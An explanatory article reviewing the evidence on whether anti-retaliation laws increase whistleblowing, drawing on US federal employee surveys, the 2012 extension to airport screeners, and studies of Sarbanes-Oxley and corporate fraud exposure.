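# Do Laws Against Retaliation Increase Whistleblowing?

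## What do anti-retaliation laws promise, and how could we tell whether they work?

A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organization who reports wrongdoing there to someone able to act on it. Reporting is internal if it stays within the organization, as when a nurse tells the hospital's board about false billing, and external if it goes outside, as when an engineer writes to the safety regulator. Employers sometimes fire, demote or shun whistleblowers. Since the late 1970s, a growing number of countries have passed anti-retaliation statutes, which forbid such punishment and give the whistleblower a remedy.

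*The Money or the Media?* (Dworkin and Brown, 2013) describes legislators' theory that fear of retaliation keeps witnesses quiet, so banning retaliation should lead to more reports, less retaliation and, eventually, less wrongdoing. In his 2007 *Testimony* to a US House subcommittee, the law professor Richard Moberly argued in economic terms that the public gains from a report while the person who makes it bears most of the burden, so reducing that burden should bring more people forward. Dworkin and Brown think the theory has failed, and "spectacularly" so at protecting whistleblowers. Assessments of whether people report more are less certain. *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions* (Moberly, 2012) reviewed ten years of the best-known American statute for private companies and called the broader evidence "at best, inconclusive".

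### The terms of a statute

An anti-retaliation law may protect only civil servants, only employees of listed companies, or anyone connected to the organization through work. In *From Principle to Practice*, Robinson and Feinstein (2025) surveyed 57 lawyers and civil society groups about 48 countries. Of these, 27 cover both the public and the private sector, six protect only public employees, and five leave out people such as former employees, contractors or job applicants. People in national security work often have less protection. In *Are whistleblowing laws working?*, Feinstein, Devine and colleagues (2021) count 14 countries where intelligence or law enforcement staff have weaker rights than other public employees. The U.S. Code, under *Government Organization and Employees*, excludes units that the President determines are mainly engaged in foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

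A person covered by the statute must still make a protected disclosure, which is a report whose subject, recipient and form meet the law's conditions. According to the US Trade and Development Agency's *Whistleblower Protection Laws*, a US federal employee must reasonably believe that the information shows a breach of law, serious mismanagement or waste of money, an abuse of authority, or a significant and definite threat to public health or safety. An employee whose reasonable belief turns out to be wrong is therefore still protected, but leaking legally secret defense or foreign affairs information is not. Robinson and Feinstein found 21 countries that let a person skip the internal channel and go straight to an outside authority. Going to the press is riskier because most laws outside the United States protect it only in exceptional circumstances, as Feinstein and colleagues note.

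These conditions can determine whether a worker is protected at all. Before 2002, US federal law protected private employees in what Moberly calls "silos". A worker punished for reporting a breach of the Clean Air Act had a legal claim, but one punished for reporting accounting fraud usually did not. When Sherron Watkins, an accountant at the energy company Enron, warned its chief executive about the company's books in 2001, Enron's outside lawyers advised that neither Texas law nor federal statutes protected her.

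Some laws also make retaliation easier to prove. Ordinarily, the person who sues must show that the employer acted because of the report, and an employer can nearly always point to some other reason. Under the US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, a federal employee has to show only that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the decision, meaning that it affected the decision in any way. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report. Robinson and Feinstein found some version of this burden of proof reversal in about 18 of their 48 countries.

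Common remedies for someone who wins include the old job, lost wages and the cancellation of any disciplinary measure. According to Robinson and Feinstein, few countries offer interim relief, a court order that restores the job or pay while the case is pending. Feinstein and colleagues think few other features matter as much in practice, because cases drag on for years and an employer who pays nothing in the meantime has little reason to settle. Legal costs also matter, since lawyers' fees often exceed a year's salary. Some laws give the employee only 30 to 60 days to bring a claim, and many people take longer than that to learn that the law exists.

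Feinstein and colleagues graded national laws against 20 features of this kind. Australia and the United States scored 16, while Canada, Lebanon and Norway scored 1. The grade measures only the text of one statute, so it can mislead even about a country's law on paper. Feinstein and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that Norway's general labor law already protects employees well.

### From one country to about sixty

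*Whistleblower Protections* (Dinoso and Jencka, 2026) traces American protections back to the late 1700s. But federal employees had no statute against reprisals until the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections for Federal Employees*. Congress passed the Act after the Watergate scandal. It banned retaliation and created an Office of Special Counsel, which could receive a report, require the agency concerned to investigate, and send the findings to Congress and the President. Private employees gained protection piecemeal, through at least 18 federal statutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law*.

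Australian states followed in the early 1990s, after an inquiry exposed systemic government corruption in Queensland. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Alphabetical List of Enacted Whistleblower Laws Globally* (2026) dates Israel's law to 1997, the United Kingdom's to 1998, South Africa's to 2000 and Japan's to 2004, and shows laws passing much more often after 2010. Feinstein and colleagues counted 48 countries with national laws in 2021, up from none at the start of 1978. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive then led to more. In *Whistleblower protection in 2026*, Terracol (2026) estimates that by June 2026 roughly 60 countries had dedicated and fairly comprehensive laws, and around 150 had at least some protective clause.

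### Three tests

Moberly writes that scholars usually judge a whistleblowing law by whether it encourages employees to report misconduct, whether it protects them from retaliation if they do, and whether their reports stop the misconduct. Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Best-practice whistleblowing legislation for the public sector*, had found much the same aims in Australian statutes: to make disclosure easier, to ensure that someone assesses and acts on it, and to protect the person who made it.

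A law can do well on one of these questions and badly on another, though people often treat them as a single question. A statute might persuade thousands of employees to report but fail to protect their jobs, or it might compensate every victim of retaliation while regulators do nothing about the reports. Moberly judged that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 statute that followed Enron, had failed to protect whistleblowers and to correct wrongdoing, and that nobody could yet tell whether it had increased reporting.

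### A model of the decision

A little algebra helps to show how a statute could change a witness's mind. Suppose that a person who has seen wrongdoing reports it if

qB + R > r(L − S)

Here q is the chance that the report leads to action, and B is the value the person puts on that action. R is any reward, which is zero under a pure anti-retaliation statute. The chance of retaliation is r, and L is the loss it would cause. S is the part of that loss the person expects to recover through the law, minus the costs of recovering it.

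Take an accountant who thinks a report has a 40% chance of leading to action, and who values stopping the fraud as much as ten months' salary. The left side is then 4. She puts the chance of retaliation at 30% and the loss at thirty months' salary. With no law the right side is 9, and she keeps quiet. (The numbers are invented.)

A statute could lead the accountant to report by lowering r, because an employer who expects to be penalized for retaliating has a reason to hold back. In this example, r would have to fall below about 13%. The statute could instead raise S, but S would have to reach about seventeen months' salary, because she collects it only if retaliation happens and so discounts it by r. The statute could also signal that society approves of reporting. B may then rise, colleagues may be slower to shun her (which lowers L), and she may expect managers to take the report more seriously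 (which raises q). Several small changes can together be enough to change her decision. With q at 50%, B at twelve months, r at 20% and S at five months, the left side is 6 and the right side is 5, so she reports.

S can be small even when the law offers a generous remedy. Suppose a court would restore all thirty months' salary, but the accountant has a one in five chance of winning and would spend four months' salary on the case. Then S is 0.2 × 30 − 4, or two months' salary. Most retaliation claims that reach a judgment do fail. The employer can work out the same odds, so a low chance of winning keeps S small and leaves r almost unchanged.

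Every term in the model is a belief, so a law that nobody has heard of changes nothing. When Roberts (2008), in *Evaluating agency responses*, analyzed a survey of more than 7,000 Australian public employees, 54% did not know whether any whistleblowing law covered them. It is worse for the individual if people overrate their protection. S then rises and they report, so the law passes the test of encouragement because people wrongly believe it passes the test of protection. Roberts warns that such a law would be a "trap", and Feinstein and colleagues speak of "cardboard shields".

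The Australian survey also offers some evidence on signaling. In agencies where more employees believed that a law covered them, employees had more trust in how management would respond to a report (a correlation of 0.25, where 0 is no match and 1 is a perfect one). Trust was much more closely correlated with confidence in the law (0.62). Where that confidence was higher, a somewhat smaller share of employees saw serious wrongdoing that no one reported or dealt with. Neither belief in coverage nor confidence in the law was reliably linked to the reporting rate, the share of people who saw wrongdoing and reported it. These correlations don't establish cause, since employees who trust their managers may simply assume that a good law protects them.

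That last pattern also points to a gap in the model, which treats the witness as alone. If ten people see the same fraud, one report may be enough, and each can hope that somebody else will make it. Roberts therefore argues that a fall in the share of cases where nobody acts is perhaps a better result than a rise in the reporting rate. The model also treats q and r as separate, though an employer may most want to punish a report that looks likely to succeed.

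### Why the effect is hard to measure

Counting reports before and after a statute takes effect is the obvious test, but calculating the reporting rate also requires knowing how many people saw wrongdoing and said nothing. Only surveys can supply that number, and their results depend heavily on whom the researchers ask. Moberly cites a review in which the rate runs from about 4% among federal employees who had been sexually harassed to about 90% among directors of internal auditing, whose job is to report.

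Official counts can greatly understate whistleblowing. Brown and colleagues found that Australian agencies had formally recorded 5,308 disclosures under whistleblowing laws in 2002–04, while an estimate from the employee survey put the number of whistleblowers in those agencies at 67,698 in 2004–06. The difference in periods can hardly explain a gap this large. The official totals were also a poor guide to differences between states. New South Wales recorded 4,631 disclosures and Queensland 294, although nearly the same share of employees in each (12.4% and 12.7%) had reported something. The gap between the two states' totals therefore reflects how agencies recorded disclosures, and it can't show which state's law led more employees to report.

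Deterrence makes the number of reports even harder to interpret. Suppose there are 1,000 cases of wrongdoing a year and witnesses report 30% of them. A new law raises the reporting rate to 45%, and would-be offenders, who now expect exposure, commit only 600 offenses. Reports fall from 300 to 270, even though the law has both raised the reporting rate and reduced wrongdoing. A rise in reports is just as ambiguous, since it could come from more wrongdoing.

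Internal and external reports can also replace one another, because the two channels differ in how likely a report is to lead to action or retaliation. A statute that protects only people who go to a regulator may increase reports to the regulator by drawing them away from managers, without persuading anyone who would have stayed silent to speak. If a company opens a hotline that employees trust, reports to the regulator may fall even though more people are reporting overall. A study of only one channel cannot show whether people's willingness to report changed or only where they reported.

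Court records are limited evidence of whether these laws work. Feinstein and colleagues looked for retaliation decisions in 37 countries and found none in 22 of them. An empty record could mean that employers do not retaliate, that nobody reports, that victims have no faith in the courts, or that the courts do not publish their rulings. Settlements also keep disputes out of the record, and some of them happen only because the statute exists.

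The timing of these laws also makes their effect hard to isolate. The OECD, in a report quoted by Feinstein and colleagues, described whistleblower legislation in many countries as "reactive and scandal-driven". After a scandal, newspapers pay more attention, prosecutors are busier and boards are more nervous, and any of these could raise reporting without a new law. Moberly raises the same doubt about Sarbanes-Oxley, which may have made whistleblowing prominent or may just be the most visible sign of a change that was already under way.

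The best remedy is a natural experiment, a study that uses a change outside the subjects' control to compare people it affected with people it did not. If a law protects employees in one state but not similar employees in a neighboring state, the effect of a scandal that alarms both groups should cancel out of the comparison. Researchers need to know when protection began, which can be hard to establish. The Whistleblowing International Network's list dates the first laws in France and New Zealand to 2022, but Feinstein and colleagues were already grading both countries' laws in 2021. Researchers also need a ban on retaliation that was introduced without other changes to reporting, which is rare. The 1978 Act created a new office to receive reports, and Sarbanes-Oxley required company audit committees to set up channels for anonymous complaints, so even a clear jump in reporting might come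 more from the new channels than from the ban.

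## Did US federal employees report more once the law protected them?

US federal employees have been surveyed over a longer period than any other group under an anti-retaliation statute. Their reporting rate stayed flat between 1980 and 1983, apparently rose from 30% to 50% by 1992, and then seems to have changed little by 2010. Congress greatly strengthened the law in 1989, during the period when reporting rose. But a new questionnaire may account for part of the rise, and most employees in 1992 knew almost nothing about their rights. Congress first protected federal whistleblowers in 1978, and the first survey was in December 1980, so the surveys can't show how many people would have reported without any law.

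### Four laws and two enforcement bodies

Congress passed the Civil Service Reform Act in 1978 partly because of A. Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force official who lost his job soon after telling Congress about a large cost overrun on a military contract. *Whistleblowing in the Federal Government* (U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, 1993) explains that the Act made retaliation one of eleven "prohibited personnel practices" and split enforcement between two bodies. The Office of Special Counsel investigates and prosecutes. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB, or the Board) acts as a court and can order an agency to reverse what it did to an employee.

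At first, employees could take a case to the Board themselves only if they were dismissed, demoted or suspended for more than 14 days. Anyone who suffered a milder punishment, such as a bad appraisal or an unwelcome transfer, depended on the Special Counsel to bring the case. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 let employees bring those cases themselves and introduced the lighter burden of proof described in the previous section. Amendments in 1994 forbade more kinds of punishment, such as ordering an employee to undergo psychiatric testing.

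Meanwhile the courts were narrowing the law. In 2001 the federal appeals court that heard these cases ruled, in *Huffman v. Office of Personnel Management*, that the law did not protect employees for confronting a wrongdoer, such as a dishonest supervisor, about the wrongdoer's own misconduct, because doing so revealed nothing hidden. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 overturned that rule and extended the statute to airport security screeners.

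### What the Board asked, and whom

The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board must also study whether the civil service is free of prohibited practices, and it has used surveys to do so. Its *Whistleblowing and the Federal Employee* (1981) presents the first, which went to the homes of about 13,000 randomly chosen employees in 15 departments and agencies. About 8,600 replied. The Board's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984) compares those answers with 4,897 replies to a second survey in July 1983, which covered the whole executive branch except for a few bodies, such as the FBI and the intelligence agencies, whose staff come under separate rules. The Board heard from 13,432 employees in 1992 and, according to its *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), about 42,000 in 2010. Response rates ranged from 58% to 66%.

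In each survey, employees were first asked whether they had personally seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past twelve months. Those who had were asked whether they reported it, those who reported it were asked whether anyone identified them as the source, and those who were identified were asked what happened next.

| | 1980 | 1983 | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw wrongdoing in the past year | 45% | 23% | 17.7% | 11.1% |
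| Of those, reported it (family, friends and co-workers don't count) | 30%* | 30% | 50% | no figure |
| Of those, told anyone, including family, friends and co-workers | no figure | no figure | 60.2% | 65.0% |
| Of reporters, identified as the source | 76% | 61% | 53.1% | 42.5% |
| Of identified reporters, met with reprisal or threats | 20% | 24% | 36.9% | 36.2% |

*The 1980 question did not rule out co-workers.

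The second and third rows show why the published figures can't be compared directly. The 1984 report puts non-reporting at about 70%, and the 2011 report puts it at 39.8% for 1992 and 35.0% for 2010. This apparent halving is unreliable because the 2011 report's figures count an employee who complained only to a spouse as having reported. On the stricter definition, half of the 1992 witnesses stayed silent, and the 2011 report has no matching figure for 2010.

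### 1980 to 1983: no change on paper

In the 14 agencies covered by both of the first two surveys, 70% of witnesses reported nothing in 1980 and 69% reported nothing in 1983. The Board concluded that the 1978 Act had produced "no measurable progress" and suggested that legal protection alone might not be able to do what Congress had hoped.

The match between 70% and 69% is less reliable than it looks, because the Board had changed two questions. In 1980 it asked about each of ten kinds of wrongdoing. In 1983 it asked a single general question, and the share of employees in those agencies who had seen anything fell from 45% to 25%. The general question probably picked up fewer minor incidents. In 1980, 12% of silent witnesses said the matter wasn't important enough to report, and in 1983 only 1% said it wasn't serious enough. Since people report serious matters more readily, that change alone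 should have raised the reporting rate. The second change should have lowered it. On the 1983 form, the Board warned that merely discussing the matter with family, or mentioning it informally to co-workers, "is not a report". The 1980 form had no such warning, and its list of possible recipients began with co-workers. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out, but it's impossible to tell from the data.

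The law was also new and little known. In 1980, 51% of employees had never heard of the Office of Special Counsel, and fewer than half said they would know where to report wrongdoing. Among employees in the 14 agencies who saw wrongdoing but did not report it, the share who said reporting was too great a risk rose from 20% to 37% between the two surveys.

Simply counting reports in these two surveys would be misleading. About 13 or 14 of every 100 employees in these agencies both saw wrongdoing and reported it in 1980, and about eight did in 1983. That is a drop of more than 40%, but the reporting rate among employees who saw wrongdoing stayed the same.

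### 1983 to 1992: a jump with several possible causes

The Board called the rise from 30% to 50% "fairly dramatic" and suggested that employees may have taken the 1989 Act as a sign that reporting mattered. It also pointed to management programs of the period that encouraged staff to raise problems.

The form had changed again. In 1983 employees answered yes or no to whether they had reported the activity. In 1992 they got a checklist of fourteen possible recipients, and the Board counted anyone who ticked a recipient other than family, friends or co-workers as having reported. An employee who had grumbled to her supervisor about a wasteful contract might well have said no in 1983, since she had filed nothing that felt like a report. In 1992 she would probably have ticked "immediate supervisor", as 36% of witnesses did. Some of the 20-point rise could come from employees like her.

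The reasons witnesses gave for staying silent are a rough check on whether the law caused the rise in reporting. If it did, the share of witnesses silent from fear should have fallen more than the share silent because they thought nothing would be done. Employees could give more than one reason. In 1983, 34% of silent witnesses across the government cited the risk and 61% thought nothing would be done. In 1992, 33% feared retaliation and 59% thought nothing would be done. As a share of all witnesses, those silent from fear fell from about 24% to 17%, and those silent because reporting seemed futile fell from about 43% to 30%. Both groups shrank by roughly a third, which fits a general change in the workplace or the questionnaire better than a law that mainly reduced fear. The law could still have caused the rise, because a statute that signals official support for whistleblowers might also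 make reporting seem less futile.

A bigger difficulty is that few employees knew about the 1989 Act. In 1992, 67% of all employees said they knew little or nothing about what they could do if someone retaliated against them for whistleblowing, and 79% said their agency had never told them. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that most of the 19 agencies it examined had neither informed their staff of the Act nor written procedures for it. Employees who had reported wrongdoing knew somewhat more about their rights than those who had kept quiet, but they may have learned about them by going through the process.

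The 1992 survey also allowed a more direct test of the theory behind these statutes. Witnesses who believed that their rights would help them were no more likely to have reported than witnesses who did not, except that those who had considerable faith in their rights and also knew them very well reported more often. Only 23% of witnesses thought their rights would help them. The result suggests that a vague sense of being protected does little to encourage reporting and that detailed knowledge might do more, but it can't show whether witnesses gained their faith and knowledge before or after they reported.

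Miceli, Rehg, Near and Ryan (1999), in *Can laws protect whistle-blowers?*, treated the surveys of 1980, 1983 and 1992 as a naturally occurring field experiment on the changes in the law. They also found that fewer employees saw wrongdoing over the period, that more of those who saw it reported it, and that retaliation against identified whistleblowers became more common. But the 1989 Act reached nearly all of these employees at once, so there was no similar group without the new rights for comparison. Changes in the survey questions also affect the analysis.

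### 1992 to 2010: more training, little more reporting

Employees learned much more about their rights over the next 18 years, partly because the No FEAR Act of 2002 required agencies to train them. By 2010, 55% agreed that their agency had taught them what their rights would be if they disclosed wrongdoing, and 24% disagreed. More than half thought the protections against reprisal were adequate.

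Among employees who said their agency had taught them their rights, 74% thought the protections were adequate, compared with 14% of those who said it had not. Training may have produced some of that confidence. But agencies that train their staff may also treat whistleblowers better, and employees who distrust management are likely to answer both questions negatively.

The Board judged that employees' willingness to take action that could lead to change "was not substantially changed". If ignorance of the law had been the main thing holding witnesses back, reporting should have risen noticeably. The share who told nobody fell from 39.8% to 35.0%, but the Board puts the margin of error for these smaller groups at up to five points. The share who told an immediate supervisor fell from 35.9% to 33.4%, and the share who went to an inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, fell from 5.6%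 to 5.1%. Reports to the Office of Special Counsel rose from 0.7% to 1.1%. The largest increase, from 3.8% to 8.8%, was in the category "other", which could cover almost anything.

The 2010 survey doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger law, though. The 1994 amendments had added protection, but *Huffman* and other rulings had since taken some away. Far fewer employees also said they had seen wrongdoing, so the share of the whole workforce who told anyone about it fell from about 11% to 7%.

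### Did the laws reduce retaliation?

Reprisals and threats became more common after the 1989 Act, and the rate then held steady. In 1983, 24% of identified whistleblowers said that management had punished or threatened them within the past year. The figure was 36.9% in 1992 and 36.2% in 2010. (The appendix to the 2011 report gives 36.3% and 35.9%.) The wording of this question barely changed, so it can't easily explain the rise.

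However, these percentages leave out reporters who stayed anonymous, whose share grew. In 1992, 53.1% of reporters said someone had identified them as the source, compared with 42.5% in 2010. If unidentified reporters suffered no reprisal, as the Board assumes, the average reporter's risk of reprisal fell from about 20% in 1992 to 15% in 2010. So reporting became somewhat safer, but apparently because more people avoided detection. Those who stayed anonymous may also have been the employees who could do so most easily, leaving the most exposed in the identified group.

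The surveys reached only current employees, so they missed some of the worst cases. Someone fired for whistleblowing would appear only after winning the job back or finding another federal job. The Board found it odd that 8.9% of the people who reported reprisals in 2010 said they had been fired.

The law also did not cover much of what whistleblowers described. The most common complaint in 2010 was being shunned by co-workers or managers (63.5% of those who reported reprisals, up from 48.8% in 1992), which is not a "personnel action" that the statute forbids. But official punishments became more common as well. Denial of promotion rose from 18.5% to 38.9% and suspension from 2.5% to 14.7%. Only about 400 people in the 2010 survey had experienced reprisals or threats, so these figures are imprecise, but the increases are well outside the margin of error. Employees may also be wrong about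 why they were denied a promotion, and the Board never checked their claims against agencies' files.

Employees who took action over a reprisal or threat in 1992 rarely gained by it. Of these employees, 45% said it had got them into more trouble, 44% said it had made no difference, and only 9% said the agency had withdrawn the reprisal. Employees nevertheless turned to the two enforcement bodies more often over time. In 1992, 1.9% of those who reported reprisals or threats complained to the Office of Special Counsel and 1.7% filed with the Board. By 2010, the figures were 9.2% and 4.0%, even though employees lose most of the cases the Board decides.

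### How much does protection matter to a witness?

In 2010 the Board asked all its respondents how important nine considerations would be in encouraging them to report. Danger to people's lives came first, at 97%, followed by serious cost to the government (92%) and the prospect that someone would correct the problem (90%). Protection from reprisal came seventh, at 62%, ahead only of praise from management (34%) and a cash award (16%). The Board concluded that employees care more about whether a report will achieve something than about their own safety.

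The 62% is almost certainly a mistake. For each consideration, the appendix gives the percentage of employees who chose each of five answers, from "very important" to "unimportant". These percentages add up to 99% or 100% for the other eight considerations, but to only 77% for protection from reprisal. The share who answered "somewhat important" looks wrong, because it is printed as 2.5% and had been 23.8% in 1992. If the true figure was about 25.6%, the total is about 100%, and protection from reprisal mattered to about 85% of employees and ranked fourth. Counting only "very important" answers, it ranked third at 59.3%, slightly ahead of the prospect of a correction at 57.4%.

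What silent witnesses said about real cases still supports the Board's broader point. In all three surveys that asked, they cited futility more often than fear. When the Board gave employees a longer list of worries in 2010, 54% said that believing nothing would be done would affect their decision, and 37% said they would worry about suspension, demotion or dismissal. That list split the fear of retaliation into many items, from promotions to training, so no single item captures it. Witnesses' behavior in 1992 also fit the emphasis on danger. Of those who had seen someone tolerate a hazard to public health or safety, 78% reported it, compared with 35% of those who had seen a colleague use an official position for personal benefit. Reporting rates thus differed by more than 40 points depending on the type of wrongdoing, which is larger than any change between surveys.

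In terms of the earlier model, q and B seem to matter to federal employees at least as much as r and S, but an anti-retaliation statute mainly affects r and S.

### Airport screeners after 2012

Most federal employees already had statutory whistleblower protection before the 2012 Act, but airport security screeners gained it only then. This allowed Kang and Rubin (2023) to compare employees at the screeners' agency with those at three other agencies before and after the change. The earlier surveys had no such comparison.

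Employees at the newly covered agency became more likely to feel able to report wrongdoing, but the gain soon faded. Managers responded differently from their staff. Perhaps the publicity around a new law reassures people until they see how their own agency treats those who speak up.

This design is better than comparing one year with another, but the study measured perceptions rather than reports. The 1992 survey suggests that the difference matters, because witnesses who trusted their rights were generally no more likely to use them. The study found only a temporary improvement in how safe employees felt, and even a lasting one would have been indirect evidence that more of them reported.

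### The enforcement bodies since 2025

These rights depend on institutions that can stop working. The Board has three seats and needs two members to rule on appeals of its administrative judges' decisions. It lacked that quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and nearly 3,800 cases piled up.

In February 2025 President Trump removed the Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, and a member of the Board, Cathy Harris. The law allows a president to remove either official only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Federal judges in Washington put both back in office. In March an appeals court allowed Dellinger's removal to take effect, and he dropped his case. In May the Supreme Court let Harris's removal stand while her case continued, and in December the appeals court ruled that the President had been entitled to remove her. Because another member had also retired, the Board again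 had no quorum from the spring until October 2025, when the Senate confirmed a second member.

New appeals to the Board rose steeply in 2025, mainly because the government was dismissing large numbers of employees. The total therefore can't show whether more whistleblowers sought protection, let alone whether more witnesses reported wrongdoing. Administrative judges kept deciding cases after the Board lost its quorum, but when an agency lost and appealed, the final ruling had to wait until the Board had a quorum again. A remedy that may take years to become final is worth less to someone deciding whether to speak. The removals also mean that an employee who accuses the administration of wrongdoing may have to seek help from officials whom the President can dismiss.

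## Did Sarbanes-Oxley bring more corporate fraud to light?

There is little sign that it did. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies their first broad federal protection for reporting accounting fraud. In the two and a half years after it passed, employees exposed a somewhat smaller share of large frauds than before, though there were too few cases to conclude much. Surveys of private-sector employees show that reporting fell, rose and fell again while the law stayed in force. The most encouraging finding is that companies reported their finances more honestly after an employee filed a retaliation complaint, but that probably has more to do with managers' fear of investigators than with protection for employees.

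### Enron and the "code of silence"

Sherron Watkins warned Enron's chief executive, Ken Lay, in an anonymous letter and then in person. Moberly writes that her supervisor, Andrew Fastow, tried to fire her when he found out about the meeting. Enron's human resources department then asked whether the company could dismiss her. In response, the outside lawyers advised that she had no protection. Watkins asked for a transfer and ended up in human resources. When the lawyers' letter became public, senators were outraged that Enron had considered firing Watkins but not its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

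At WorldCom, a telecommunications company whose bankruptcy soon surpassed Enron's, an internal investigator named Cynthia Cooper reported the chief financial officer to the board of directors. Unlike the executive Watkins had gone to, the board could overrule the company's executives, and it fired the chief financial officer.

The Senate's report on the Sarbanes-Oxley bill blamed a "corporate code of silence" for letting fraud continue. The report argued that insiders are often the only firsthand witnesses to a complex fraud, and that many who knew about these frauds had said nothing. State law was little help to them because only seventeen states had statutes protecting private-sector whistleblowers. Two people doing the same job for the same national company could therefore have quite different rights in different states.

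### A right to sue and a route to the board

Congress responded with two main measures. The first gave employees a right to sue over retaliation. A listed company may not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten or harass employees for reporting what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud. The same protection covers reports of a breach of any rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, or of any federal law on fraud against shareholders. The law protects reports to a supervisor, to someone else in the company with the power to investigate, to a federal agency or to Congress, but not to the press.

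The burden of proof is similar to the lighter one federal employees have had since 1989. Employees first file claims with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. Either side can appeal to an administrative judge, and an employee who has waited 180 days without a final decision can start again in federal court. An employee who wins can get their job back, along with lost pay and legal fees.

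The second device, which applies before anyone retaliates, is an anonymous channel for employees to raise accounting concerns. Every listed company's audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the accounts, must set one up. Dworkin (2007) notes in *SOX and Whistleblowing* that no other whistleblower statute required an anonymous channel, and that most companies met the requirement by hiring an outside hotline firm. Stock exchange rules then led companies to adopt codes of ethics, and 91% of the codes that Moberly and a co-author studied included a promise not to retaliate.

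In 2006 Moberly predicted that the channels would do more than the right to sue to stop frauds like Enron's, because executives could no longer block or water down bad news on its way to the board. Dworkin, however, thought the Act gave whistleblowers "the illusion of protection" and argued from research on earlier statutes that it was unlikely to increase reports.

### Who exposes large frauds?

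*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, all of which led to shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. The study left out suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, since many of these were probably frivolous. For each case, the researchers searched news coverage, typically about 800 articles, to work out who first brought the alleged fraud to light.

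The company's own managers or directors exposed the fraud in 64 of the 216 cases. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, more than any other group. That is 17% of the 152, or 12% of all 216. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5% of the 152, the media 13% and the SEC 7%. Enron counts as a media case because Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, rather than Watkins, with starting its exposure.

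The study then compared frauds that ended before the Act passed in July 2002 with those that ended afterwards:

| | Before the Act | After the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds not revealed by management or directors | 114 | 38 |
| Exposed by employees | 21 (18.4%) | 5 (13.2%) |
| Employees' share, weighted by settlements and fines | 15.2% | 23.5% |
| Exposed by auditors | 7 (6.1%) | 9 (23.7%) |

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the new protection had any effect, and they suggest three reasons. Keeping a job may be little comfort to someone whose colleagues shun them. An employer who can't fire a whistleblower can still pass them over for promotion. And a protected job is worth nothing if exposing the fraud bankrupts the company. In the earlier model, S covers only part of L, and L was large for the people in this study. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost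 their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed.

The fall in the employees' share is tiny and not statistically significant, though these explanations for it may be right. If employees had exposed seven of the later 38 frauds instead of five, their share would have been the same as before. When larger frauds are given more weight, the employees' share rises, but a single large fraud could account for the rise because employees exposed only five of the later frauds.

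The employees' share of exposed frauds also depends on how many frauds others expose. Auditors became much more active after 2002, when they faced new rules and had just watched Arthur Andersen collapse. If the cases auditors exposed are excluded, the employees' share falls from 19.6% to 17.2%, less than half the decline when those cases are included. Employees may have been about as willing to speak as before, but auditors exposed more of the frauds first. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that too many reforms arrived together for anyone to separate their effects.

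The period after the Act was also short. An employee had to learn about the law, discover a fraud and expose it, and shareholders had to sue, all by the end of 2004. Some employees may not have known about their new rights. This could matter, because financial professionals in one experiment were more willing to report a hypothetical fraud after reading about the Act. Dyck and colleagues say they can't tell whether the changes they found were permanent.

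The study is least able to detect the effect of the internal channels. If an accountant called the new hotline in 2003 and the audit committee stopped a fraud in its first month, there would be no scandal or lawsuit to bring the case into the data. If the committee found something serious enough to announce, the study may count the case as one that the company revealed itself. The Act would have worked in both cases, but the table would not list an employee as the source. The study is therefore better evidence about whether employees took large frauds outside the company than about whether they reported them at all.

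Another comparison in the study suggests that employees do respond to incentives. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. This matters most in industries that bill the government heavily, such as health care, where employees exposed 7 of 17 frauds (41%), compared with 19 of 135 (14%) elsewhere. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for whether an industry was regulated and its firms' typical number of management layers. Seventeen cases is a small sample, and health care workers may differ in other ways, but the gap is much larger than any change after Sarbanes-Oxley.

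Data from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners also show no increase in the employees' share. Moberly calculates from its surveys that employees were the source in 26% of cases in 2002 and about 20% in 2010. The second figure combines American and worldwide data, and many of the cases involve staff stealing from their employer rather than the kind of fraud Congress was targeting. Such figures may also miss employees who report anonymously. In a 2011 survey by the accounting firm KPMG, employees exposed 10% of detected frauds and anonymous tipsters 14%. Some of those tipsters were presumably employees, and a law that requires anonymous channels could lead more employees to report that way.

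### What employees say they do

Studies of exposed frauds can't show how many witnesses kept quiet. The Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit now called the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), has surveyed private-sector employees since 1994. It asks whether they have seen misconduct at work and whether they reported it, which gives the share of witnesses who say they reported.

| Survey year | As first published | As ECI gave it in 2024 |
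|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 64% | – |
| 2005 | 53% | – |
| 2009 | 63% | – |
| 2011 | 65% | – |
| 2013 | 63% | 64% |
| 2017 | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | – | 71% |
| 2023 | – | 64% |

The first column combines figures from Moberly, the Ethics Resource Center's *National Business Ethics Survey of the U.S. Workforce* (2014) and ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). The second comes from ECI's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2024), the newest comparable survey.

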